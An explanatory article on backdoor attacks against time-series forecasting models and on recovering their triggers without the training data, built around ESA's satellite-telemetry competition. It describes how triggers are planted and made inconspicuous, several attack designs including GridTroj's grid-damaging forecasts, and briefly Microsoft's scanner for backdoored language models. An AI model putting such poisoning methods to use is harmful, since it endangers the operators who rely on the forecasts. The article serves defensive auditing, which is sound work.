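# Recovering hidden backdoor triggers from time-series forecasting models without the training data

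## Forecasting models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A time-series forecasting model predicts future measurements from past ones. Engineers use such models to schedule maintenance at power plants, doctors use them to monitor vital signs, and spacecraft operators use them to estimate how a satellite will behave over the next few days. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce a forecast of the attacker's choosing when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model forecasts about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor.

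Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, means using a model to work out the pattern that sets off its backdoor. It is most useful to an auditor who has the model but cannot get the data used to tamper with it. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers. For forecasting models, the main evidence comes from a 2025 European Space Agency (ESA) competition. ESA is building forecasters for telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to the ground.

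### Channels, contexts and training

A multivariate time series records several quantities, called channels, at the same moments. Suppose a satellite measures a tank temperature and a heater current every ten minutes. The last four temperatures are 20, 22, 20 and 22 degrees, and the last four currents are 1, 0, 1 and 0 amperes. These eight numbers are the context. A model might predict 21 and 22 degrees, and 1 and 0 amperes, for the next two steps. These four numbers are the forecast. If the first temperature turns out to be 20 degrees and the other three predictions are correct, the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. In general, a model with C channels, a context of L steps and a forecast of H steps turns a C × L table into a C × H table.

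A neural network does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are its weights. Training searches for weights that make the error small. For example, a toy forecaster with two weights might predict the next temperature as 0.2 times the older of the last two readings plus 0.8 times the newer one, so readings of 20 and 22 give 21.6. If the true value is 20, the squared error is 2.56, and its derivatives with respect to the two weights are 64 and 70.4. Both are positive, so slightly increasing either weight would increase the error. Gradient descent therefore reduces each weight by a small step. With a step size of 0.0005, the weights become 0.168 and about 0.765, and the forecast falls to about 20.2. Real training repeats this over many contexts and, in the models discussed here, adjusts millions of weights at once.

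The data for ESA's experiments come from a public archive that Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, assembled with the agency's operations engineers. The archive's Mission1 data cover 14 years and 76 channels, with about 775 million data points. ESA anonymised the channel names, the timeline and the physical units, so outsiders cannot use knowledge of the spacecraft. In the raw data, sampling rates vary, signals drift, and planned but rare events such as manoeuvres and resets are hard for standard detection algorithms to distinguish from faults.

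For the competition described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler subset of this data. They kept only three channels, numbers 44 to 46, which are clearly periodic, whereas a satellite may transmit thousands of channels. They averaged the readings, originally about 30 seconds apart, into 10-minute steps, which left 736,417 time steps in a 28-megabyte file. The organisers acknowledge that averaging may lose some detail and outliers, though not in the triggers, which they added afterwards.

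### What operators do with forecasts

Flight control teams cannot inspect thousands of parameters by hand. According to *Artificial Intelligence-based short-term satellite health forecasting* (De Canio, Krstova and colleagues, 2024), these teams tend to review recent data for a few selected parameters and extend the curves by simple methods. De Canio and colleagues built their system, 4caster, around the ESA satellite CryoSat-2. It forecasts many parameters together and can report departures from normal behaviour. ESA runs it on one mission, and an extension to others is planned.

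Forecasts also inform decisions about resources. Mars Express, which has orbited Mars since 2003, keeps its equipment warm with 33 heater lines that use much of the available electricity. Petković, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Machine-learning ready data on the thermal power consumption of the Mars Express* (2022) that operators must estimate this consumption in advance to know how much power remains for science.

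Some anomaly detectors also rely on forecasting models. Telemanom, a widely used detector proposed by NASA engineers, predicts the next few values of a channel and treats a large gap between prediction and measurement as a sign of an anomaly. An attacker who can manipulate the forecast could widen the gap to raise an alarm about a healthy satellite, or in principle narrow it to hide a real fault.

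### Why the model needs fine-tuning

A forecasting model trained only once becomes less accurate as the satellite's data changes. Temperatures, voltages and orientation angles shift as the environment changes, the satellite manoeuvres and its equipment ages. Operators can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train its existing weights on newer data. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, where the model adapts to the new conditions but loses accuracy on the old ones.

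De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025), in *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, measured the trade-off on Mission1. They simulated monthly updates, training on the first three weeks of each month and testing on the last. Their forecasters were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step. They compared retraining on the whole history ("cumulative"), training on only the current month ("naive"), and training on the current month plus a small buffer of older data ("replay"). The table gives the mean squared error of each method.

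| Update method | 5 related channels | 42 channels of one subsystem | 56 monitored channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.102 | 0.298 | 0.277 |
| Naive | 0.390 | 1.185 | 0.843 |
| Replay | 0.092 | 0.297 | 0.328 |

Naive updating cut memory use by about 90 percent, but its error was three to four times that of cumulative training. Replay cut memory use by around 72 percent and kept the error close to the cumulative level, so it is the obvious candidate for routine use. However, it also involves training the model on new data every month. An attacker could spoof the spacecraft's signals, alter them in transit or change the files on a server, and each update could then carry the altered data into the model's weights. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues identified this threat with ESA's operations engineers and proposed the competition around it in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting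 for Space Operations* (2025).

Large pretrained forecasters may make some of this updating unnecessary. *Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* tested four of them on the ESA archive without fine-tuning, and most beat a seasonal baseline that repeats the value from one cycle earlier. But pretrained models also have training data, and their users can usually see even less of it.

### The N-HiTS model

The competition models all use the N-HiTS architecture (Neural Hierarchical Interpolation for Time Series). *N-HiTS* (Challu, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for long forecasts, where the networks of the time became slow and their predictions erratic. The architecture splits the work by time scale, so some parts of the network handle slow trends and others handle fast fluctuations.

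The model is built from blocks. Each block first shortens its input with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short window. With a window of 8, a context of 400 readings shrinks to 50. A small network then turns the shortened series into coefficients, and the block interpolates between them to fill in the whole forecast. Ten coefficients joined by straight lines across 400 steps can describe only a slow curve, while two hundred can follow much faster changes. Blocks near the input use large pooling windows and produce few coefficients, and later blocks use smaller windows and produce more.

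Each block also produces a "backcast", its reconstruction of the part of the context that it has accounted for. The next block receives what is left over. If $x_\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, $b_\ell$ its backcast and $f_\ell$ its contribution to the forecast, then

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - b_\ell, \qquad \text{forecast} = \sum_\ell f_\ell .$$

Pooling discards information, which makes it harder to work backwards from the model to an input. For example, pooling in pairs turns both 3, 7, 5, 2 and 7, 1, 4, 5 into 7, 5, so anything computed from the pooled values is the same for both sequences. Blocks with finer pooling may still separate the two, so the loss is partial.

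In the original design, each channel's forecast depends only on that channel's history. ESA's version comes from Darts, an open-source forecasting library, and handles several channels together. ESA's configuration has 4 stacks of 4 blocks, with two layers of 512 neurons per block, and 12,708,248 weights in total. The model takes 400 time steps as input and predicts the next 400. At 10 minutes a step, the input and the forecast each cover a little under three days. With three channels, the model has 1,200 input values and 1,200 output values.

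Kotowski and colleagues trained one clean N-HiTS model on the full three-channel series. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, to minimise mean squared error over seven passes through the data. Every poisoned model in the competition is a fine-tuned copy of this clean model. They chose N-HiTS because ESA's operations centre uses it in developing telemetry forecasts and is considering it for deployment. The 4caster system already in service is a transformer, a different kind of network, so results on N-HiTS may not apply to it.

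### Where backdoors come from

Backdoor research began with images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-back images. The dishonest trainer adds a small mark to copies of some training images, gives the copies false labels and trains the network on them along with the originals. When the mark was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit, the classifier's error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9 percent of marked digits. The customer's check could not catch the backdoor because the held-back images contained no marks.

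In a test on traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned network classified about 90 percent of stop signs marked with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph, taken near the researchers' office, of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it.

The result most relevant to fine-tuning comes from Gu and colleagues, who took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network was 74.9 percent accurate on clean Swedish signs but 61.6 percent accurate when the trigger was present. The backdoor was weakened but still had an effect, so fine-tuning on clean data does not necessarily remove an existing backdoor.

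Attacks on time series came later and first targeted classifiers, such as those for physiological signals. Both *TimeGuard* (2026) and *Mind the Intention* (2026) name BackTime, published in 2024, as the first attack on forecasting models. A forecaster outputs continuous numbers, so an attacker can choose any curve as the target, whereas an attack on an image classifier can only produce a wrong label from a fixed list. In ESA's models, the backdoor makes the forecast repeat the trigger's shape.

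A backdoor differs from an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, crafted to make a model fail even though it has not been tampered with. An attacker using a perturbation leaves the weights alone and looks for a weakness that arose by accident in training. Gu and colleagues describe such weaknesses as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker planting a backdoor first picks a pattern and then changes the weights so that the model responds to it. The pattern can be inconspicuous, or one that will occur anyway.

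That last possibility worries ESA's researchers. An attacker who knows how a certain manoeuvre appears in the telemetry could poison the model to predict it again and again. Kotowski and colleagues expect consequences ranging from false forecasts that confuse mission controllers to, at worst, a spacecraft repeatedly entering safe mode, a protective state in which it suspends normal work and waits for help from the ground. Entering safe mode can use a lot of fuel. Mars Express did so several times in 2011 because of a faulty memory unit. SpaceRef's *Mars Express Observations Temporarily Suspended* (2011) reports that each entry took about as much fuel as six months of normal operations, because the craft had to manoeuvre to find the Sun. ESA halted science in October to save propellant, and its *Return to full science operations* (2012) announced the recovery the following February.

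That episode involved no forecast. A false forecast on the ground could lead to safe mode only if an engineer or an automated procedure acted on it, so the risk depends heavily on how much authority operators give the model.

### Gradient descent on the input

Training adjusts a network's weights while holding the data fixed. An auditor who has the trained model can use the same calculation to adjust the data instead, with the weights fixed, and most trigger reconstruction methods rely on this.

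With its original weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the toy forecaster predicts 21.6 from readings of 20 and 22. The auditor wants to find a change to the readings that would raise the forecast to 25. The squared distance from that target is 11.56, and its derivatives with respect to the two readings are −1.36 and −5.44, so raising either reading reduces the distance. A step of size 0.5 raises them to 20.68 and 24.72, which brings the forecast to about 23.9. Further steps would close the rest of the gap. The amounts added so far, 0.68 and 2.72, form a candidate pattern.

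The newer reading moved four times as far as the older one because its weight is four times as large. The auditor recovered the pattern's shape from the model, without training data. To find a trigger rather than a quirk of one context, the auditor adds the same candidate to many different contexts and follows the average derivative. A competition trigger spans 75 steps in three channels, so the search has only 225 unknown numbers, compared with 12.7 million weights in training.

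A small problem can still be hard, because a real network's error surface has many dips and gradient descent settles into whichever one lies downhill from its starting point. Clean models also respond to changes in their inputs, as the toy forecaster just did. Researchers have found universal adversarial perturbations for image classifiers, which are single patterns that disrupt a clean network on many different images. A pattern with a strong and repeatable effect is therefore weak evidence of tampering until the auditor has also tried it on a clean model.

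The example also assumed a target of 25. An auditor of an image classifier can try each label in turn, but a forecasting model has no list of labels, so before starting the search its auditor has to assume something about the response the attacker wanted.

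## What counts as a trigger in a forecasting model

Participants in the ESA competition did not have to guess the response. The organisers told them that each backdoor makes the forecast repeat its own trigger. Kotowski and colleagues define such a trigger by two conditions:

$$f_p(X) \approx f_c(X), \qquad f_p(X+T) \approx f_c(X) + T .$$

Here $f_c$ is the clean model, $f_p$ the poisoned one, $X$ a context without a trigger, and $T$ the trigger, a table of 3 channels by 75 steps. The left-hand condition means that the two models make nearly the same forecast from ordinary data. The right-hand condition means that adding the trigger makes the poisoned model produce the forecast the clean model would have made without it, plus a copy of the trigger. Since $T$ is shorter than the 400-step context, $X+T$ means adding its values to 75 consecutive steps and leaving the rest unchanged. The copy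 also fills 75 steps of the forecast.

A small example has one channel, six steps of context, six of forecast and a trigger of 1, 3, 1.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context $X$ | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Context with trigger, $X+T$ | 20 | 22 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Clean model's forecast from $X$ | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Poisoned model's forecast from $X$ | 26.0 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
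| Poisoned model's forecast from $X+T$ | 26.0 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 |

The response is the difference between the last two rows, $R = f_p(X+T) - f_p(X)$. It is 0.9, 2.8 and 1.1 at steps 2 to 4, close to the trigger itself, and zero elsewhere. To count as a trigger here, a pattern must also have this effect in more than one context. The same bump added to a falling temperature, or to a different part of the context, should produce a similar bump in the forecast.

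### How the organisers built the test models

To plant each trigger, Kotowski and colleagues split the last tenth of the telemetry, about 73,600 steps, into three equal parts. They left the first part clean so that the model would keep its normal behaviour during fine-tuning. To the second part, one thirtieth of the whole series, they added between 50 and about 60 copies of the trigger at intervals of 400 steps. They fine-tuned all of the clean model's weights on these two parts together. The third part also contained triggers, and they used it to test whether the backdoor had been implanted.

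The model learns to copy the trigger because of how the copies are spaced. A context and a forecast are each 400 steps long, so when one copy lies in the context, the next usually lies in the stretch that the model must predict. Forecasting another copy therefore reduces the training error. Attacks on image classifiers usually attach false labels to the marked images, as BadNets did. In forecasting, the later part of the series is the label, so an attacker only needs to alter the series.

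The organisers stopped fine-tuning as soon as the error on triggered contexts fell below 0.000006, to keep the poisoned model close to the clean one. For six triggers they lowered the threshold to 0.000003 or 0.000002 to get a stronger effect. If this error is the mean square over all 1,200 forecast values, as in training, a forecast that omitted a 75-step sine wave of amplitude 0.05 in one channel would have an error of about 0.000078, thirteen times the usual threshold. A short pulse adds less to the average, so a model could meet the usual threshold while reproducing the pulse poorly.

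The organisers discarded triggers that the model ignored or responded to too weakly. For every trigger they kept, they confirmed that the clean model showed no significant reaction. The test set therefore consists of backdoors that N-HiTS learned well, and results on it may not apply to an attacker who accepts a weaker response.

Of the 45 models, 28 have a trigger in one channel, 10 in two channels and 6 in all three. The organisers fine-tuned the remaining model, number 37, on clean data only, so its "trigger" is a table of zeros. Any clean model meets both conditions when $T$ is zero, so the definition is only useful if it requires $T$ to be nonzero.

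### Triggers that replace readings

Researchers who design attacks have changed most parts of this definition. To describe the variants, let $A(X)$ be the context after the attacker has altered it and $B(X)$ the forecast that the attacker wants. The general condition is then

$$f_p(A(X)) \approx B(X),$$

and the competition is the case where $A(X) = X+T$ and $B(X) = f_c(X)+T$.

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces readings instead of adding to them. It overwrites the last few before the forecast with a new shape, measured from the last genuine reading. In the example above, the last genuine reading is 22, so writing the shape 1, 3, 1 over the last three readings turns 23, 24, 25 into 23, 25, 23. The readings change by 0, +1 and −2. If the temperature had been steady at 22, the same trigger would have changed them by +1, +3 and +1.

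No single pattern added to the signal reproduces both cases, so an auditor looking for this kind of trigger has to try candidates that replace readings and compare the resulting values instead of the changes.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets, including the road-traffic dataset PEMS03. On PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting models, the triggered forecasts had a mean absolute error of 17.52 relative to the attacker's target, compared with 35.62 for ordinary forecasts by clean models. The attack raised the error on clean data from 17.27 to 18.23. The triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's target as normal forecasts are to real traffic.

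### Responses that do not copy the trigger

BackTime also lets the attacker choose a response that looks nothing like the trigger. The attacker specifies a target pattern, and the triggered model should forecast the last genuine value plus that pattern. If the value is 22 and the pattern is 0, −2, −4, the forecast is 22, 20, 18, regardless of what the clean model would have predicted.

This makes the response harder to recognise. In the warming example, the clean forecast starts with 26, 27, 28, so the response is −4, −7, −10. If the temperature had been steady at 22 and the clean model had predicted 22 throughout, the response would be 0, −2, −4. Averaging the responses over many contexts would obscure the pattern, so an auditor would learn more by comparing the triggered forecasts and checking whether very different contexts lead to the same shape.

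The attacker has some freedom in choosing that shape. Lin and colleagues tried a cone, an upward trend and an up-and-down curve on PEMS03 with TimesNet, one of their three forecasting models. The triggered forecasts missed these targets by 20.83, 21.96 and 20.96, while the clean model's ordinary forecasts missed them by 28.63, 29.32 and 33.09. Error on clean data rose by 3 to 6 percent.

### Triggers that depend on the input

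BackTime uses a small network that takes the measurements just before the trigger and generates a shape to suit them, within a size limit. The auditor would therefore need to recover the rule that turns recent measurements into triggers, which may be much harder than recovering a single fixed shape.

*TimeGuard* compares fixed and generated triggers on PEMS03, again averaging over three forecasting models. A fixed random trigger brought the forecasts to within 17.77 of the target, and BackTime's generated triggers to within 14.20. Error on clean data was about 17.6 in both cases. Tailoring the trigger to the input made the attack more effective without visibly reducing accuracy, although the fixed trigger already worked fairly well.

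A universal optimised trigger falls between these two. The attacker refines it by computation but then uses it unchanged on every input, so an auditor could write it down as one table, even if it looks as strange as a generated trigger.

### Triggers spread over channels and time

BackTime puts its trigger at the very end of the context, in the channels whose forecasts it is meant to change. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops both restrictions by splitting the trigger into fragments and placing them in different channels at different distances from the forecast. The readings that most influence a forecast need not be the latest ones, since temperature, for example, may affect electricity demand several hours later.

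Fragments of the trigger can also appear in channels whose forecast doesn't change. Someone who notices an odd forecast of electricity demand will probably inspect the history of demand first, and may find only part of the trigger there. In practice, the affected channel usually carries a fragment, because its own past tends to influence its forecast more than any other channel does. In the main experiments, the trigger occupies 14 of the 96 context steps in each of two channels and changes the forecast of one channel.

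To find such a trigger, an auditor has to alter several channels at once, let the position of the change differ between channels, and check the forecasts of all channels. A search that changes one channel at a time could miss a backdoor that needs both fragments.

Xiang and colleagues tested BadTime on 42 combinations of dataset and forecasting model, predicting 96 steps ahead. The average error relative to the attacker's target was 0.288 with BadTime, 0.673 with BackTime and about 0.72 without a backdoor. BackTime, which its designers had tested only on 12-step forecasts, barely worked at this length. BadTime raised the error on clean data by only 0.7 percent on average. On a 720-step forecast, it still reduced the error relative to the target from 0.960 to 0.505.

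These results assume a more powerful attacker than ESA's scenario does. Xiang and colleagues imagine a customer who gives its data to a dishonest company to train the model, which lets the company change both the data and the training procedure. An attacker who can only tamper with telemetry might not be able to carry out as strong an attack.

### Delayed responses

In BackTime, the response starts immediately after the trigger and at the same step in every affected channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose a separate delay for each channel. In its example, an attacker interferes with traffic readings at six in the evening. The manipulated forecast could show congestion on the main highway an hour later, and on the roads around metro stations later still.

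The trigger's shape encodes the chosen delays, so one poisoned model responds to a family of triggers. An auditor who checks only the first steps of the forecast could see nothing unusual. The search must allow for a response that starts at any step of the forecast, independently in each channel, and a small change to the candidate trigger may move the response instead of weakening it.

Liu and colleagues built two versions of the attack. On weather data, the first version's forecasts missed the target by 3.48 at the chosen positions and the second's by 3.68, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. The first version made the models noticeably worse on clean data, with an error of 15.63 against 10.69 for models poisoned by BackTime. The second kept that error at 10.81, so the attacker gave up very little control to stay inconspicuous. The advantage over BackTime was smaller on PEMS03, where the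 better version missed the target by 17.21 and BackTime missed it by 22.04.

### Responses chosen for the damage they cause

A forecast can match the attacker's target closely and still do little harm. *Mind the Intention* (June 2026) describes GridTroj, an attack on local power grids that selects false forecasts by their effect on the grid's operating decisions. It builds them from stretches of real data that would lead to costly decisions, adjusting the data within physical limits so the forecasts look plausible. The trigger may be spread across several separate parts of the past few days of data.

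In one simulated case, the backdoor made the model overestimate solar power. As a result, the grid's batteries stored too little energy in advance, and the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt the charging of electric cars. The settings of the voltage-control equipment did not change. In a version where the operator could not limit car charging, the scheduling software found no workable plan.

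An auditor who ranks candidate triggers by the size of the response could miss this one. To detect it, the auditor has to run the forecast through the scheduling software and compare the resulting decisions with those based on a clean forecast. That requires access to the software and some knowledge of how operators use it.

The clearest evidence of GridTroj's strength comes from a voltage-control task on four standard test networks, where the aim is to limit power losses and unsafe voltages. Decisions based on triggered forecasts had an average relative gap of 0.873 from the best possible result, compared with 0.462 for BackTime and 0.110 for a clean model. On clean inputs for the 33-node network, GridTroj's mean absolute error was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for the clean model.

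### When the clean model reacts too

Consider a forecaster that simply repeats the last 400 readings. Any bump in the context reappears in the forecast. If this forecaster takes the place of both $f_c$ and $f_p$ in the competition's definition, it meets both conditions for every possible $T$, although nobody has tampered with it. The two equations alone therefore cannot separate a backdoor from ordinary forecasting of repeated patterns. They need a third:

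$$f_c(X+T) \approx f_c(X).$$

The organisers ran this check on the clean model, and it works well for the patterns they designed to be foreign to the data. It may give less clear results for more realistic attacks, because some of them start from patterns that a clean model already responds to. BadTime takes its initial trigger from real readings that came before a stretch resembling the target, and then refines it. A clean model given those readings may already forecast something like the target.

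In such cases, an auditor with a clean model can subtract its response from the poisoned model's:

$$\big[f_p(X+T)-f_p(X)\big]-\big[f_c(X+T)-f_c(X)\big].$$

If the bump in the forecast reaches 3 degrees in the poisoned model and 1 degree in the clean one, fine-tuning accounts for 2 degrees of it. Any cut-off between an ordinary difference and a backdoor is a judgement, since fine-tuning on harmless data also changes how a model responds. Even a large difference does not prove malice. Kotowski and colleagues point out that the model may have learned the response from a legitimate new sequence of commands.

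### When the context holds only part of a trigger

Forecasting models read a window that slides along the series, so the window often contains only part of a trigger. Lin and colleagues assume that the backdoor activates only when the context contains the whole trigger, and Liu and colleagues do the same. Both groups use this rule to decide which windows to count when optimising their triggers. The rule is an assumption, not a measurement of how a poisoned model responds to a partial trigger.

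ESA's models may well respond to part of a trigger. If the 400-step interval runs from the start of one trigger to the start of the next, 74 of every 400 possible contexts contain no complete trigger. Most of these contexts end partway through a trigger, and its remaining steps fall in the forecast. Fine-tuning on them trains the model to complete the pattern, so it could respond to half a trigger with the missing half. The competition's definition does not cover this case because it defines the response as a full copy of the trigger. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by placing candidate triggers well inside the context and testing the edges separately.

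Some partial triggers work almost as well as whole ones. Trigger 20 is a Morlet wavelet, a short burst of waves that fades towards both ends. Kotowski and colleagues found that the poisoned model responds similarly when the burst comes slightly earlier or later in the 75-step trigger window. Such a shift cuts off only values close to zero, so several patterns fit the definition about equally well. A single short peak could be in positions even further apart, and the organisers tried to avoid such triggers.

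## What the auditor can see, and why the poisoned data may be missing

The definitions above compare models and contexts without using the data that planted the trigger. With that data, the auditor's job could be trivial. The competition's triggers are additive, so subtracting an untouched copy of the telemetry from the poisoned copy leaves the trigger, repeated every 400 steps. But Kotowski and colleagues explain that an auditor may not have the data because of limited permissions, because of federated learning, or because the model comes from elsewhere, such as a subcontractor or a computer on board the spacecraft.

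### How the data goes missing

The most ordinary obstacle is restricted access. An outside auditor relying on ESA's Mission1 archive, for example, would not know what channel 44 measures, because the archive is anonymised. According to Kotowski and colleagues, ESA also limits its catalogue of AI security risks, which covers data poisoning and backdoors, to registered users from its member states.

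Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changed weights, which a coordinator averages. Google has trained word suggestions for its Gboard phone keyboard this way, so that what people type stays on their phones. Suppose three satellite operators share a forecaster and return 0.82, 0.78 and 0.95 for one of its weights, making the new shared value 0.85. An auditor can see the 0.85, and perhaps the three operators' values, but not the telemetry that raised the third one.

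Subcontracting is common in the space industry, and the competition is an example. KP Labs, a Polish company, and the Warsaw University of Technology carried out the underlying project with ESA funding. The closest case for models on board a spacecraft is φ-sat-1, an ESA chip that discards cloudy images before the satellite sends its data down. Weber and Franke (2024), in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, mention it among existing uses of AI in space. φ-sat-1 only filters images, but if a model kept learning in orbit from data that the satellite then discarded, the ground would receive new weights and no record of the data used to train them. Weber and Franke also list the risk that someone deletes the training data by mistake or a system failure destroys it.

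In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took up the same problem outside the space industry when it announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, explains why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt a model that someone else trained, and they can see little or nothing of the original data. Inspecting the finished model requires no control over how it was made. TrojAI's test rounds covered images, text, malware detection and reinforcement learning, but not time series.

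### The argument for searching the model

The case for trigger reconstruction depends on the auditor being unable to get the poisoned data and on ordinary performance tests failing to reveal the backdoor. If both are true, the auditor can find evidence only in the model, and so has to search it.

The second premise holds even if the test data contains the trigger. Suppose one test context in 10,000 contains the small sine wave discussed earlier, and the real telemetry does not repeat it afterwards. The poisoned model wrongly forecasts a second wave, which adds about 0.000078 to the error of that forecast. Averaged over the whole test, the increase is 0.0000000078, which nobody would notice. Checking the worst individual forecasts might work better, but manoeuvres and faults in the telemetry also produce much larger errors.

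The argument does not show that a search will succeed. It also assumes that the operator wants to use this model, but the operator could reject any model that arrives without its training data.

A contract could require the contractor to hand over the training data. This is a reasonable demand of a subcontractor working with stored telemetry, and it would remove much of the problem. It cannot recover data that a spacecraft has discarded, and organisations often choose federated learning because they do not want to hand their data over. A dishonest contractor could also deliver a clean file and keep the poisoned one. To check the file, the auditor would have to repeat the training, so the contract would also need to cover the code and its random settings. Repeating the training would take little compute at the competition's scale. Matching weights would show that the file is genuine. A mismatch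 would be harder to interpret, because differences in hardware or software can also change the result.

Kotowski and colleagues add that having the data may not help much, because a trigger is usually hard to spot by eye, with simple statistics or with anomaly detection. That is plausible for their own triggers, which have a range comparable to the signal's and affect only one thirtieth of the series. An auditor who also had an untouched copy of the data could find the trigger by subtraction, and even without that copy, its regular spacing might reveal it. Cutting the poisoned stretch into pieces of 400 steps and averaging about 55 of them would shrink random variation roughly sevenfold and leave the trigger at full size, although some of the telemetry's own cycles could also remain. The auditor would have to guess the spacing, and an attacker could vary it. Some defences screen training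 data more thoroughly, but they also require access to it.

Retraining on trusted data, where it exists, is the most complete alternative. It has to start from clean or random weights because further training of the suspect model may leave the backdoor in place, as it did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. A satellite operator would also have to leave out the recent telemetry, which the attacker may have altered, and so give up the update. With a vendor's model, the operator may never have had comparable data.

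Provenance records, which document where data came from and who handled it, detect a different set of attacks. An operator can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. If the file is later changed, its hash will no longer match the stored one. This check can't detect spoofed telemetry, because the values were already false when the hash was computed. An insider can also defeat it if they have the authority to change a file and approve the new version. Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because recruiting one is probably easier than breaking in.

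A record that lists only the web addresses of the training data may also fail to reveal poisoning, because the data at an address can change. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk by Will Pearce about large datasets whose parts sit on many different web domains. Some of those domains expire, and whoever buys one can serve altered data from an address that developers still trust. A hash of the original contents would reveal the change.

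An operator who can use all three measures has much less need to reconstruct triggers. Searching for them is most justified when the training data wasn't kept and the model can't be retrained. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

### Levels of access

How much a search can find depends on what the auditor has besides the model. Each row of the table adds something to the row above.

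| The auditor has | What this makes it possible to compute |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model alone | Forecasts from invented contexts, their derivatives with respect to the input, and statistics of the weights |
| Plus clean data | The average response to a candidate trigger in real contexts, and the model's normal error |
| Plus the clean predecessor | The part of the response that fine-tuning added, and the change in every weight |
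| Plus hints about the trigger | A search over a fixed number of values, with a score for how well the response fits the expected form |

An auditor who has the model usually has its weights, and can use them to compute exact derivatives. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the forecasts has to estimate the derivatives. For a competition trigger, this means changing each of its 225 values in turn, which takes 225 extra forecasts per context for a single step of gradient descent.

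With clean data, an auditor can test how the model responds in the conditions it will meet in use. An auditor who also has the training code can train a new clean model on that data as a partial replacement for the clean predecessor. The new model's weights will differ from the predecessor's, but the auditor can use it to check whether clean models in general respond to a candidate trigger.

With the true predecessor, the auditor can make a much closer comparison. Since harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights, the auditor would want to fine-tune another copy of the predecessor on trusted data and compare the two sets of changes.

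Hints narrow the search and help the auditor recognize the backdoor's effect. If the trigger could fill the whole context, the search would have 1,200 unknown values instead of 225. Without knowing the form of the response, the auditor can look for a strong effect but cannot tell which one comes from the backdoor.

The organisers gave competitors the clean telemetry, the clean model, the training code and the length of the trigger. They also disclosed the form of the response and said that the triggers are additive and that no model contains more than one. The documentation included an example trigger, whose size the winner used as a starting point. The organisers withheld the triggers' shapes, the delay before the response and the details of the poisoning process. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would not normally know the trigger's length, and say they disclosed it to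 keep the computation manageable.

Competing teams could also submit their reconstructions up to three times a day and receive an average score against 15 of the true triggers. They could use this score to find out whether a change to their method had helped. An auditor doesn't have the true triggers, so can't score reconstructions this way.

The top two teams were given the clean model, but their formulas for scoring candidate triggers use only the poisoned model and clean contexts. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some of the best solutions to compare the two models' weights. They have details of seven of the top 14 teams, all of which searched for input patterns instead, and the researchers do not know whether weight comparison performed badly or nobody tried it. In practice, the best results came from the second level of access plus the hints. The competition provides no evidence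 about recovery from a poisoned model alone, which would be considerably harder.

### Searching without clean data

An auditor with no telemetry would have to make up contexts. Sine waves and random curves are easy to generate but may look nothing like the training data. In ESA's configuration of N-HiTS, the context and the forecast have the same size, so the auditor could instead start with any context, feed the forecast back in as the next context, and repeat. The series might come to resemble normal telemetry or drift into something no spacecraft would produce.

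The closest precedents are attacks. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, as Reese and colleagues describe it, the attackers had a trained model but not its data. They used the model to reconstruct a synthetic dataset, then used that dataset to plant a backdoor. TrojanTime, published in 2025, also poisons time-series classifiers without the original training data. These attacks suggest that an outsider can change a model without the real data, but they do not show that an auditor can recover a trigger from a forecaster that way.

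Statistical analysis of the weights needs no inputs. However, Reese and colleagues found that it works best on smaller models and when the auditor has reference models to compare with, which may also be unavailable.

An auditor can sometimes recover more from a language model than from a forecaster. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for backdoored language models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the Microsoft researchers who built it found that such models tend to memorise their poisoning data and can leak it, including the trigger. A language model can write at length from almost no prompt, so the auditor may be able to find memorised data in its output. A forecaster needs a full context before it produces anything, so even if it has learned to complete a partial trigger, the auditor still has to supply the first part.

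### Recorded attacks

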